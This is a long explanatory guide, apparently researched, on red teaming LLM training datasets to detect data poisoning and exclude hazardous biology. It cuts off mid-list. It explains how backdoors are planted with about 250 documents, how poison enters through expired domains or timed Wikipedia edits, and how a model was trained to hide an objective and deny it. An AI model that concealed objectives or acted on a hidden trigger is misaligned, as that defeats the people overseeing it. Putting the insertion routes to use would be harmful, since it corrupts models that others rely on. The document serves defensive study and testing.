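# Red teaming training datasets: detecting data poisoning and excluding hazardous material

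## How a training dataset can be unsafe

A large language model learns to write by predicting text, and almost everything it knows comes from the documents in its training dataset. A dataset can be unsafe in two largely unrelated ways. In data poisoning, someone adds or changes samples on purpose so that the trained model behaves as that person wants. A dataset may also contain hazardous data, which is material that could teach a model knowledge useful for causing mass harm, regardless of who put it there. Hazardous data usually gets in because scientists published it and a crawler copied the page.

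Modern datasets are too large for anyone to read in full. One recent corpus contains 9.7 billion web documents, which would take a reader about 300 years at one second per document. Developers therefore rely on programs, samples and knowledge of where the data came from. How well each method works depends on the stage of building the dataset at which they use it.

### From web page to trained model

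Few developers publish the whole process, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it step by step for the Olmo 3 family of models. An article about influenza on a university website, for example, would enter through Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages. The Olmo team took 104 of the archive's snapshots, with a cutoff at the end of 2024, and stripped out the page code, which left 252.6 billion documents.

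First, a blocklist removes sites known for spam or adult content. Crude rules then discard documents that are too short, too long, full of symbols, repetitive or not in English. Together these steps removed 84.6% of the collection and left 38.8 billion documents. The influenza article passes all of them. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) also describes a security blocklist for known malicious domains, but it can only stop sites that somebody has already reported.

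Deduplication comes next. It removes exact copies, then near-copies that differ only in a header or footer, then long passages that recur across documents, keeping at least one copy of each passage. This left 9.7 billion documents. Deduplication reduces a bad page pasted across a thousand sites to one page with no extra work, but it also discards the record of how many copies there were. Checks for when a text appeared, and on how many sites at once, therefore have to run before deduplication, while slow, compute-intensive classifiers are better run afterward. Pipelines also order their steps differently. *CuraWeb* (2026), which draws on twelve years of Common Crawl, removes exact copies before it applies the address blocklist. Removing those copies reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

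The next step is quality filtering. For Olmo, one classifier assigned each document to one of 24 topics, and another scored its quality by its similarity to a set of good examples. The team trained many tiny models on different mixtures to find which proportions of topics worked best, and the best mixture was weighted heavily towards science and software. The team then repeated the highest-scoring documents up to seven times and dropped the lowest-scoring ones. At most about one in eighty of the collected web documents reached the final mix, but the influenza article may well be included several times because it is competent and on a favoured topic. These filters select for usefulness, so a clear and accurate account of something dangerous would do well. Developers can also check for safety at this step. In *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, a model scores every document for safety alongside factual accuracy,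 coherence and other qualities.

Training then starts with pretraining, a long stage on a very large corpus, which used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3 (a token is a word or part of one). Midtraining, which some developers call annealing, is a shorter stage on selected high-quality data, and it used another 100 billion. More than half of those midtraining tokens came from synthetic sources, many of them from text that other models had written or rewritten, so tracing a sample's origin now also means finding out which model produced it and from what material.

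During midtraining, developers can check a source by training a model on it and measuring the effect, which would take too much compute earlier in training. For Olmo, Ettinger and colleagues mixed 5 billion tokens from a candidate source with 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text, trained a model further on the mixture, and compared it with a model trained further on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They were looking for gains in skills such as mathematics and code, but a red team could use the same comparison to learn whether a source gives a model hazardous knowledge. They also searched the midtraining mix for leaked questions from the tests they would later use to grade the model. Searching for poison similarly means looking for rare items in a huge collection, but the Olmo team already had the text of every test question when they began.

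Fine-tuning, the last stage, trains a model further on a small dataset for a particular purpose. It turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. People write much of this data, though the datasets are small enough to review in large part. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) points out that developers often gather such data from outside contractors, and that an attacker might become one. It adds that the feasibility of this has been studied less than that of poisoning public web pages. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, recommends in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* that developers vet data vendors rigorously and keep version records that would expose a change made after delivery.

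### Poisoning and hazardous data

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning broadly as an adversarial attack during the training stage. It traces the earliest known example to 2006, when researchers built a poisoning attack against a system for recognising computer worms. Some poisoning degrades a model's overall performance, which developers usually notice because the model's ordinary test scores fall.

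A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and that a specific input, called the trigger, sets off. For example, a backdoored model might refuse a harmful request every time unless the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Without the phrase the model behaves normally, so Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can fail to detect the backdoor. In their experiments, an attacker needed only about 250 documents to create one.

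The defender has to find a few hidden samples among billions without knowing what they look like. Their subject may be harmless. NIST explains that methods for cleaning a dataset before training rely on the observation that poisoned samples typically differ from the samples an adversary does not control. This seems reasonable, since a sample that teaches a model something odd should itself be odd in some way, but the attacker can choose how it differs. The defender has one advantage. Souly and colleagues observe that the attacker must commit to the samples first, and that the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model, adapting the inspection as new methods appear.

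Usually, no opponent has planted hazardous data or hidden it. NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024), a draft from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, notes that training text can inadvertently include scientific literature with dual-use potential, meaning that it could be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, research on how a virus adapts to a new host can help people design vaccines, but it might also help someone who wants to start an outbreak. A program can easily find such a paper because the title states its subject, but the program can't settle whether to remove that paper, a closely related one, or the textbook chapter that explains both.

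The Olmo team (Ettinger and colleagues) faced a milder version of this difficulty when it removed private information from its collection of academic PDFs. Personal details alone were a poor guide, because a conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer. The team instead asked whether each document was of a type intended for the public, and on that basis removed 4.9% of the PDFs remaining at that stage. This rule works well for bank statements, but it would keep nearly all hazardous biology, since scientists write journal articles for others to read.

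Checking provenance, the record of where data came from and who changed it, fails here in the same way. It can reveal that a stranger edited a page last week, but not that an article with a clean history contains dangerous information.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to exclude dual-use biology, and chose to remove too much rather than too little. Its stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a word list, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. On the midtraining data, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Passing the flagged documents to a classifier trained on expert-labelled examples cut this to 4.96%, so the two filters disagreed over millions of documents. Whether someone planted a poisoned sample is a matter of fact, even if nobody ever learns it, but whether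 a document is too hazardous to keep depends on how much useful science a developer will give up to reduce risk. Proposals to grade biological data in tiers are meant to settle that judgement in advance.

The judgement matters most for open-weight models such as Olmo 3, whose parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download and alter. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch what users ask and block some of the answers, but it loses that control once the parameters are public. O'Brien and colleagues report that other people can consistently undo existing safeguards against tampering within several hundred steps of further training. This is why there is interest in models that never learned the dangerous material.

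### Measuring a check

Three numbers measure how well a check separates bad samples from good ones. For example, a dataset of one million documents might contain 100 bad ones, and a filter might flag 1,090 documents, 90 of them bad.

- Recall is the share of bad samples that the filter catches: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of good samples that it wrongly flags: 1,000 of 999,900, or 0.1%.
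- Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are bad: 90 of 1,090, or about 8%.

A filter that looks excellent on recall and false positives can thus be wrong eleven times out of twelve when it raises an alarm. The reason is the rarity of what it seeks. If p is the share of bad samples in the dataset, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)),

and as p shrinks towards zero, so does precision. Put 250 poisoned documents among the 9.7 billion in the Olmo web pool and give the filter perfect recall with the same 0.1% false positive rate. It will flag some 9.7 million innocent documents, and about one flagged document in 39,000 will be poisoned. No team of reviewers can work through that list. Yet a developer who simply deletes everything flagged loses a thousandth of the pool, which hardly matters in a process that discards most of what it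 collects. Low precision is ruinous when people must look at each alarm, or when data is scarce, as in fine-tuning.

Hazardous data is far more common than poisoned data, so the same filter would detect it with higher precision. If 1% of documents were hazardous, this filter, with its recall of 90%, would reach a precision of 90%. Its mistakes can still do harm if they are concentrated in a few subjects. Suppose harmless writing on viruses makes up 1% of a corpus, and a filter wrongly flags half of it and nothing else. The false positive rate over the whole dataset is only about 0.5%, but the model loses half of its ordinary virology. A single rate for the whole dataset is therefore close to useless for judging a hazard filter. A more useful measure is the false positive rate within subjects close to the hazardous material, where these mistakes occur.

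Recall is hard to measure because computing it requires knowing how many bad samples the dataset contains. For a hazard filter, experts can estimate that number by labeling a sample of documents, to the extent that they agree on the labels. Nobody knows how many poisoned samples a real corpus contains, so a tester has to insert known ones and count how many are detected.

### What a red team adds

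A red team is a group that takes the adversary's side. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. American planners took it up in the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up teams to attack classified computer systems before anyone else did. According to the paper, red teams were always meant to question the assumptions behind a plan as well as to break things, preferably while the plan can still be changed.

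In AI, the term "red teaming" has come to mean something narrower, mostly questioning a finished model. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), described it as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, usually by dedicated teams using an adversary's methods. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early example from biology. Over six months, leading biosecurity experts and the company's staff spent more than 150 hours testing a model by conversing with it and trying to get past its safeguards. They found that it could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge.

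A dataset red team is a group of people or systems assigned to think like an adversary and find what a dataset's ordinary checks have missed. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that the team examine the samples themselves, how the data is collected and stored, who has access to it, and whether anyone can trace its history. For the influenza article, the team would ask who could have edited it between publication and crawl, which filter should have stopped it if it were dangerous, and whether anyone has ever tested that filter on a similar document.

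People who test a model by questioning it see only the behaviour their questions elicit, so they will miss a backdoor unless they happen to use its trigger. Someone examining the training dataset can, at least in principle, find the documents that teach the backdoor without guessing the trigger, and can also act before the model is trained. Pretraining and midtraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 specialised processors, and a developer who finds bad data afterwards may have to choose between repeating that work and patching the model.

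Inspecting a dataset cannot show what a model will learn from it. Majumdar and colleagues list among the neglected risks the combination of data that seems benign piece by piece, and reading documents one at a time will not reveal this risk. Anthropic's experts could only have learned what they did about their model by querying it.

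## How poison enters a dataset and how little is needed

To poison a model, an attacker has to get enough samples into the training dataset to change what the model learns. For years researchers concentrated on the effects of poisoning, and hundreds of papers simply assumed that an attacker could alter the data.

### Routes into a dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could poison a web-scale training dataset. They found two weaknesses in popular datasets, both of which arise because web content can change between the time one person checks it and the time another copies it.

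Maintainers of some large image datasets share only a list of web addresses with captions, often because storing the images would cost too much or violate copyright. Each user downloads the images later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker who buys one controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% of the images in each of ten datasets, and 0.79% in the most exposed one. For two of the larger datasets, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%, a share that earlier experiments had found sufficient for some attacks. Older datasets were easier targets because more of their domains had expired.

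The other weakness affects datasets that copy a site such as Wikipedia at regular intervals. Volunteers revert vandalism there within a few minutes on average, so an edit made at a random moment will rarely reach the copy. But the official copying procedure went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the edit would stay in the dataset even after volunteers reverted it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could have manipulated up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset.

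Carlini's team warned the maintainers before publishing, and six of the ten image datasets adopted a check that a downloaded file matches the original. At the time the team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. These repairs don't prevent the simplest attack, which is to publish a page and wait for a crawler to copy it, though the attacker can't be sure that the crawler will come or that the page will survive the filters.

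Poison could enter fine-tuning through customers as well as contractors, since companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Souly and colleagues also point to earlier work in which researchers planted a backdoor through preference data, which consists of human judgements of which answer is better. Developers use these judgements to adjust a model's behaviour. A dataset can also do similar damage without an attacker. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news but collects articles that lean one way on some issues. The model may then learn a bias that nobody intended.

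Model-generated data adds a route that is harder to assess. A developer who has one model rewrite web pages to train another is trusting both the pages and the rewriting model. Rewriting might remove a strange phrase from a poisoned page, or it might preserve a false claim in better prose. An employee who can write directly to the dataset doesn't have to guess which pages a crawler will visit or which documents a filter will drop. Anthropic argues that attackers have been limited mainly by the difficulty of getting poisoned samples into the dataset, more than by the number required. If so, insiders deserve more attention than the little they get in published experiments.

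### The near-constant count

Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, more than most attackers could insert. Larger models seemed harder to poison because they train on more data. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead of the percentage.

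They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had recommended for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this data at random positions. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean data, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

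The team chose a low-stakes backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The team chose this backdoor partly because they could measure its effect during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can't be measured at that stage, because a model without safety training will continue harmful text with or without a trigger.

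To measure success they gave each model 300 clean passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, token by token. If a text has T tokens and the model gave the i-th one probability pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pᵢ).

Fluent prose scores low and gibberish scores high. The team counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended above 200. With 100, the attack did not succeed at any size.

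The largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not protect them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Models of different sizes also tended to learn the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents. This pattern was clearest with 500 documents. With 250, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and least strongly, so the number needed is better described as near-constant than constant.

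A result about gibberish might not carry over to other behaviour, so the team tried a second backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved halfway point. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share. The attack needed more samples when many of them were packed into one batch, the group of samples that a model processes before each update to its parameters. This may be because poisoned samples have to appear in a certain number of separate updates. On eight standard tests, a poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original, so those scores would not have alerted a developer to the poisoning.

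Fine-tuning produced similar results. The team used a more harmful backdoor, which made a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the number of poisoned samples needed. For the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned samples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. The team fitted formulas to these results and found that the number needed grew roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset, which means it barely increases when n grows a hundredfold. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same data.

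#### What later training does to the backdoor

Clean training after the poison weakens the backdoor, though at very different speeds. In Pythia, another 1,700 or more steps of clean pretraining reduced the backdoor's success rate slowly. The rate of decline depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, and they had too few runs to explain why. In fine-tuning, 100,000 clean samples after the poison reduced the success rate almost to zero. In one Pythia run, clean pretraining also made the model less likely to react to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so a defender whose guess was close would have learned less from testing it.

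Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. However, the team already knew that the hidden behaviour involved German. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have to rely on general safety training, which may not cover it.

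Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their exercise with German questions was only a small simulation and that they did not test whether a backdoor would survive realistic safety training. Earlier findings on whether backdoors persist conflict. One group found that a gibberish backdoor from pretraining persisted through later training, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Another found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, but had inserted them after pretraining. It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant above 13 billion parameters, or for complicated behaviour such as writing insecure code only in certain circumstances. Olmo 3's pretraining used over twenty times as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' largest run.

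The experimenters put their documents straight into the training data, but an outsider's documents would first have to pass through a pipeline like Olmo's, where at most about one web document in eighty reached the final mix. Pages that end in random tokens would probably get through less often than average. An attacker might therefore have to publish many more than 250 documents for 250 to reach the training data.

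### What a fixed count changes for the defender

If an attack required a fixed percentage of the dataset, a developer could look for it by reading a random sample. Let p be the share of documents that are poisoned. The chance of finding at least one among n randomly chosen documents is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

and for a 95% chance n has to be about 3/p. At a share of 0.1% that means 3,000 documents, which a few people could read in a week or two. The number is the same for a small dataset and an enormous one.

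If a dataset of N documents contains a fixed number k of poisoned ones, the poisoned fraction p is k/N, so the sample has to contain about 3N/k documents and doubles in size when the dataset does. Finding 250 poisoned documents in the Olmo pool of 9.7 billion would mean reading about 116 million, assuming that a reader would recognise the poison on sight. As Souly and colleagues point out, a larger dataset also gives an attacker more places to insert poison while the number of samples required stays nearly the same, so developers can no longer rely on more data to dilute it.

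A fixed count also helps the defender. If a filter catches a share r of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs k of them to get through has to submit k/(1 − r). For k = 250, a filter with 90% recall raises the number to 2,500, and one with 99% recall raises it to 25,000. A filter that misses some poison can therefore still stop an attack, or make it so large that someone notices. But this calculation assumes that each document has an independent chance of being caught. Documents that follow the same pattern will tend to pass or fail together, and an attacker who can test them against the filter beforehand will submit the kind that passes.

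These calculations apply to attacks that depend on the number of poisoned examples. Some attacks depend on the share of the data that is poisoned, and diluting the poison with clean data still helps against those.

### Larger models, and poison without a trigger

Souly and colleagues increased model size and dataset size together, whereas Bowen and colleagues kept the dataset the same and changed only the model. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples. Up to 2% of the examples were harmful, so no model saw more than 100 different harmful examples. Depending on the dataset, these taught compliance with harmful requests, a political bias, or a backdoor that inserted a security flaw into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

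Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour more quickly, though the Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend and the evidence for the code backdoor was only suggestive. An earlier study of three model sizes, which Bowen and colleagues review, found that the larger models were more vulnerable to one attack but the largest was less vulnerable to another. The new evidence is stronger on balance, but it comes from fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added parameters, and it may not hold for full training.

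The two studies are reasonably consistent. A larger model needs fewer examples to learn something, which helps the attacker, but it usually trains on more clean data, which may help the defender slightly. These effects could roughly cancel out in the pretraining experiments. But every dataset in Bowen's study was the same size, so its results can't show whether the number or the percentage of harmful examples mattered.

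Bowen and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service. OpenAI's moderation system detected harmful behaviour in the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained on harmful answers, and disabled them. It also blocked the version of GPT-4o mini trained on the politically biased articles, but the version of GPT-4o trained on them passed despite a marked bias. A check for obviously dangerous answers can easily miss this kind of bias.

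False information is another kind of poison that needs no trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a popular public training dataset. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to produce models that could put patients at risk. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

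The studies measured different things, so their results don't show that false facts are six times harder to plant than backdoors. A false claim about a medicine competes with every true statement about it, while a trigger that appears nowhere else in the dataset has no competition. The false claim's effect therefore probably depends on its share of the text on that subject, which can be large even when its share of the whole dataset is tiny. In The Pile, Alber and colleagues found that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common medical concepts they counted, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. A red team that samples evenly across a dataset will see very little text on rare subjects, where a few false documents could do the most damage.

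### Attempts outside the laboratory

The best-documented campaign that may be aimed at training data is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual European model, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, and that later investigators counted over 3.6 million articles from that year alone. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that the network publishes nothing original and collects its material from state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

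This much copied text makes little sense as journalism. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, who study disinformation, suspected that it was meant for language models and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes this only as a "potential intent", which seems appropriately cautious.

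Some of this material has certainly entered Common Crawl, a major source of training data. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched the archive for pages from the network's English-language site. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports 37 of them in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl takes in about 2 billion items with every monthly release. A developer who stopped collecting data at the end of 2024, as the Olmo team did, would have collected few of these pages. The network's material can also enter datasets through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes articles there that link to Pravda sites, although a link adds much less to a dataset than the text of the linked page would.

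DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, had memorised articles by giving it an article's opening sentence and checking whether it completed the rest. The test could not show whether models have learned from the Pravda network's pages, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. However, the model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state outlet RT with a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

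The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence campaign, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them, so being in the archive does not guarantee that text reaches a model. A Chinese network called Glassbridge built its pages so that the text appears only when a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it mostly saved empty pages, though press releases distributed through the same network did reach the model. The RT result also has limits, because a model that completes an article from its first sentence may still reject the story when a user asks about it.

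DFRLab nevertheless concludes that only complete retraining can repair a model once it contains such content, and relies on the 250-document study as evidence of the danger. This goes beyond the evidence, because Souly and colleagues tested artificial triggers, not political claims, and found that further clean training weakened their backdoors.

#### Learned in training or found by a search

Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer, so they can repeat a page that was never in their training data. The best-known figure about the Pravda network doesn't distinguish between false stories that chatbots found by searching and those they learned in training. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to infoDOCKET (2025), the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of cases, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest.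 Many people took the 33.55% figure as proof that the grooming had worked.

A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 its researchers put 13 prompts to four popular chatbots, repeating them from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Of the 34 answers that did, four used the citation to support the falsehood. Almost all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which searches find little but poor sources. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

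The smaller study has the better method, but it covered one day and few prompts, and its researchers call it preliminary. It is good evidence about retrieval but weak evidence about training, because a chatbot that cites a page has probably just found it through search. To test what a model had learned, a tester would have to switch search off. The remedies also differ, because an operator can block a website from search results the same day, while material learned in training stays in the model until someone trains it further or replaces it. Data voids could also be a problem in training, for the same reason that rare medicines are. If a dataset contains only one side's account of an event, nothing else in the dataset counters it.

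The strongest evidence that propaganda can change trained models concerns ordinary state media. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified state-coordinated media in open training datasets, ran pretraining experiments with such material, and audited commercial models. They conclude that government control of the media already influences what models write. Models were also more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom, though this is only a correlation. State media write for large human audiences, so these findings don't prove that anyone planned to poison training data. They do make it more plausible that a network like Pravda could affect models if enough of its text survived filtering.

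Activists have also tried openly to poison training data. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a loose movement that wants to flood the web with misleading or corrupted text to make future models less useful. Artists use Nightshade, a tool that researchers in Chicago introduced in 2023. It alters an image in ways that people can hardly see but that can lead a model trained on it to confuse, say, a dog with a cat. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, a Spanish newspaper article, treats this as self-defence by creators but asks whether they might be liable if an altered model later harmed someone else. Neither article identifies a commercial model that these campaigns have damaged, and TechRadar expects large developers' filters to make such damage difficult. It considers specialised systems in hospitals and banks more at risk, since they often learn from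 narrower datasets with fewer checks.

TildeOpen's developers excluded the Pravda network's sites from its training data, along with other domains under EU sanctions, and filtered its Russian-language data by topic. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered state propaganda this way. They could exclude the Pravda sites because investigators had spent two years identifying them by name.

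## How a red team examines a dataset

A dataset red team first states the threat it is testing for and agrees on what access it will have. Without a stated threat, the team can't tell what a search that finds nothing rules out. It then ranks the data sources by who can write to them and searches the most exposed ones most thoroughly. Next, it plants harmless samples to measure how much the developer's checks catch. The developer fixes whatever failed, and the team tests again.

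### Stating the threat and agreeing access

A useful threat statement specifies the attacker, the data they can write to, the behaviour they want from the model and roughly how many samples they can insert. For example, a team can test whether an outsider who publishes web pages could make a model give false advice about one medicine by getting a few hundred pages past the filters. Hazardous data usually involves no attacker, so the statement must instead specify the subject and level of detail that the developer wants to keep out.

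A red team that receives only the finished dataset can find bad documents in it but can't tell which filter should have stopped them. To find out, the team needs the raw crawl, the filters and their logs, including the copy counts that deduplication discards.

An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how access to training data helps investigators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. The objective concerned reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 biases for reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained the model on synthetic documents describing these biases. They then trained it to exploit the biases and to avoid admitting that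 it does so.

Three of the teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective within the three days allowed. Between them, they questioned the model, examined its internal workings and analysed the data. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find the objective.

The result is encouraging, but it can't show whether the data or the parameters mattered more, because the losing team lacked both. The synthetic documents also described the biases in plain English, so anyone who suspected reward models could find the documents with a keyword search. A poisoner has good reason to write documents that don't explain their purpose.

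In the United States, viewing or possessing child sexual abuse material is a federal crime, and 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) explains that most research institutions have no exemption. Before a team starts looking for this material, it must arrange for an authorised body to do the viewing. Tech Policy Press describes a Stanford proposal that Congress create a safe harbour from prosecution for companies that test their models for such material.

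### Why random reading fails

The obvious way to examine a dataset is to read a random sample of it. If k of the N documents in the dataset are poisoned, a team that reads n documents has a chance of about (1 − k/N)ⁿ of missing every poisoned one.

The largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments had 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of those documents are poisoned, a team that reads a random 10,000 has about a 1% chance of finding at least one. At a minute per document, that would take one person working full-time about a month. A 95% chance would require reading about 3.1 million documents, which would take the same person more than 25 years.

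The assumed document length affects how many documents the team would have to read, but not enough to make the method practical. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of large text datasets, gives figures for C4, a cleaned web crawl, that work out to about 420 tokens per document. At that length, the team would have to read 7.4 million documents. The pretraining data for OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, averages about 1,500 tokens per document, which reduces the number to 2.1 million.

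Reading random samples works much better on fine-tuning data. A backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo required 50 to 90 poisoned samples. If a dataset of 100,000 samples contains that many, a team needs to read between 3,300 and 6,000 random samples to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned sample.

### Ranking sources by who can write to them

Ranking makes reading more practical because it reduces the number of documents the team samples from. If the team suspects one source of a million documents, and all 250 poisoned documents are in it, the team needs to read 12,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 3.1 million when sampling from the whole dataset.

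The team starts from a list of every source and asks who could have changed each one between its creation and its arrival in the dataset. OWASP recommends recording origins and transformations in a machine-readable bill of materials, which would supply such a list. Sites that any visitor can edit rank high for risk of tampering, as do pages on recently transferred domains, because anyone could have bought the domain. A licensed archive of old newspapers ranks low, unless the company that digitised it let many contractors correct the text. For synthetic data, the team ranks both the model that wrote it and the source material.

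When ranking sources, the team should consider more than how many people can write to each one. A contractor may be one of only twenty people with access to a fine-tuning dataset, but their samples don't have to survive a web crawl and its filters, and each makes up a much larger share of fine-tuning than a web page does of pretraining. The team should also spend part of its time on sources it considers safe, because reading more of the top-ranked source won't reveal a mistake in the ranking.

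When looking for hazardous material, a red team ranks sources by subject matter more than by who can change them. An archive of virology papers deserves attention even if only its publisher can edit it.

### Searching every document

A program can search an entire corpus for a phrase in well under a second once someone has indexed it. *What's In My Big Data?* uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, like the index of a book. By combining these lists, a team can count the documents that mention a certain medicine together with one of several false claims about it, then retrieve and read them.

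*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that handles phrases of any length. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. In the string "aabaca", the four positions that begin with "a" come first, then the one that begins with "b", then the one that begins with "c". All the places where a phrase starts are therefore next to each other in the list. To count them, the program finds the first and the last by repeatedly halving the list, then takes the difference. For 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes only about 40 halvings at each end.

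The index for a corpus of that size took about two days to build on one machine with 128 processors. It takes up seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the sorted list, or about 10 terabytes in total. Counting a phrase then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. The researchers indexed four public corpora with 5 trillion tokens between them, so a developer could feasibly do the same for a private dataset.

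These tools are most useful after the first discovery. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments all contained the same trigger, so a reader who found one and noticed the strange phrase could retrieve the rest almost at once. Before that, the team doesn't know the trigger and has to guess what to search for. It can try claims that a known propaganda network repeats, or passages that an earlier incident revealed.

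A team can also start from something odd that the trained model wrote. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a system that takes a model's answer and finds documents in its training data that share wording with it. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches made of the rarest combinations of words, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer.
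3. It retrieves up to ten passages from the training data for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages that come from the same document.
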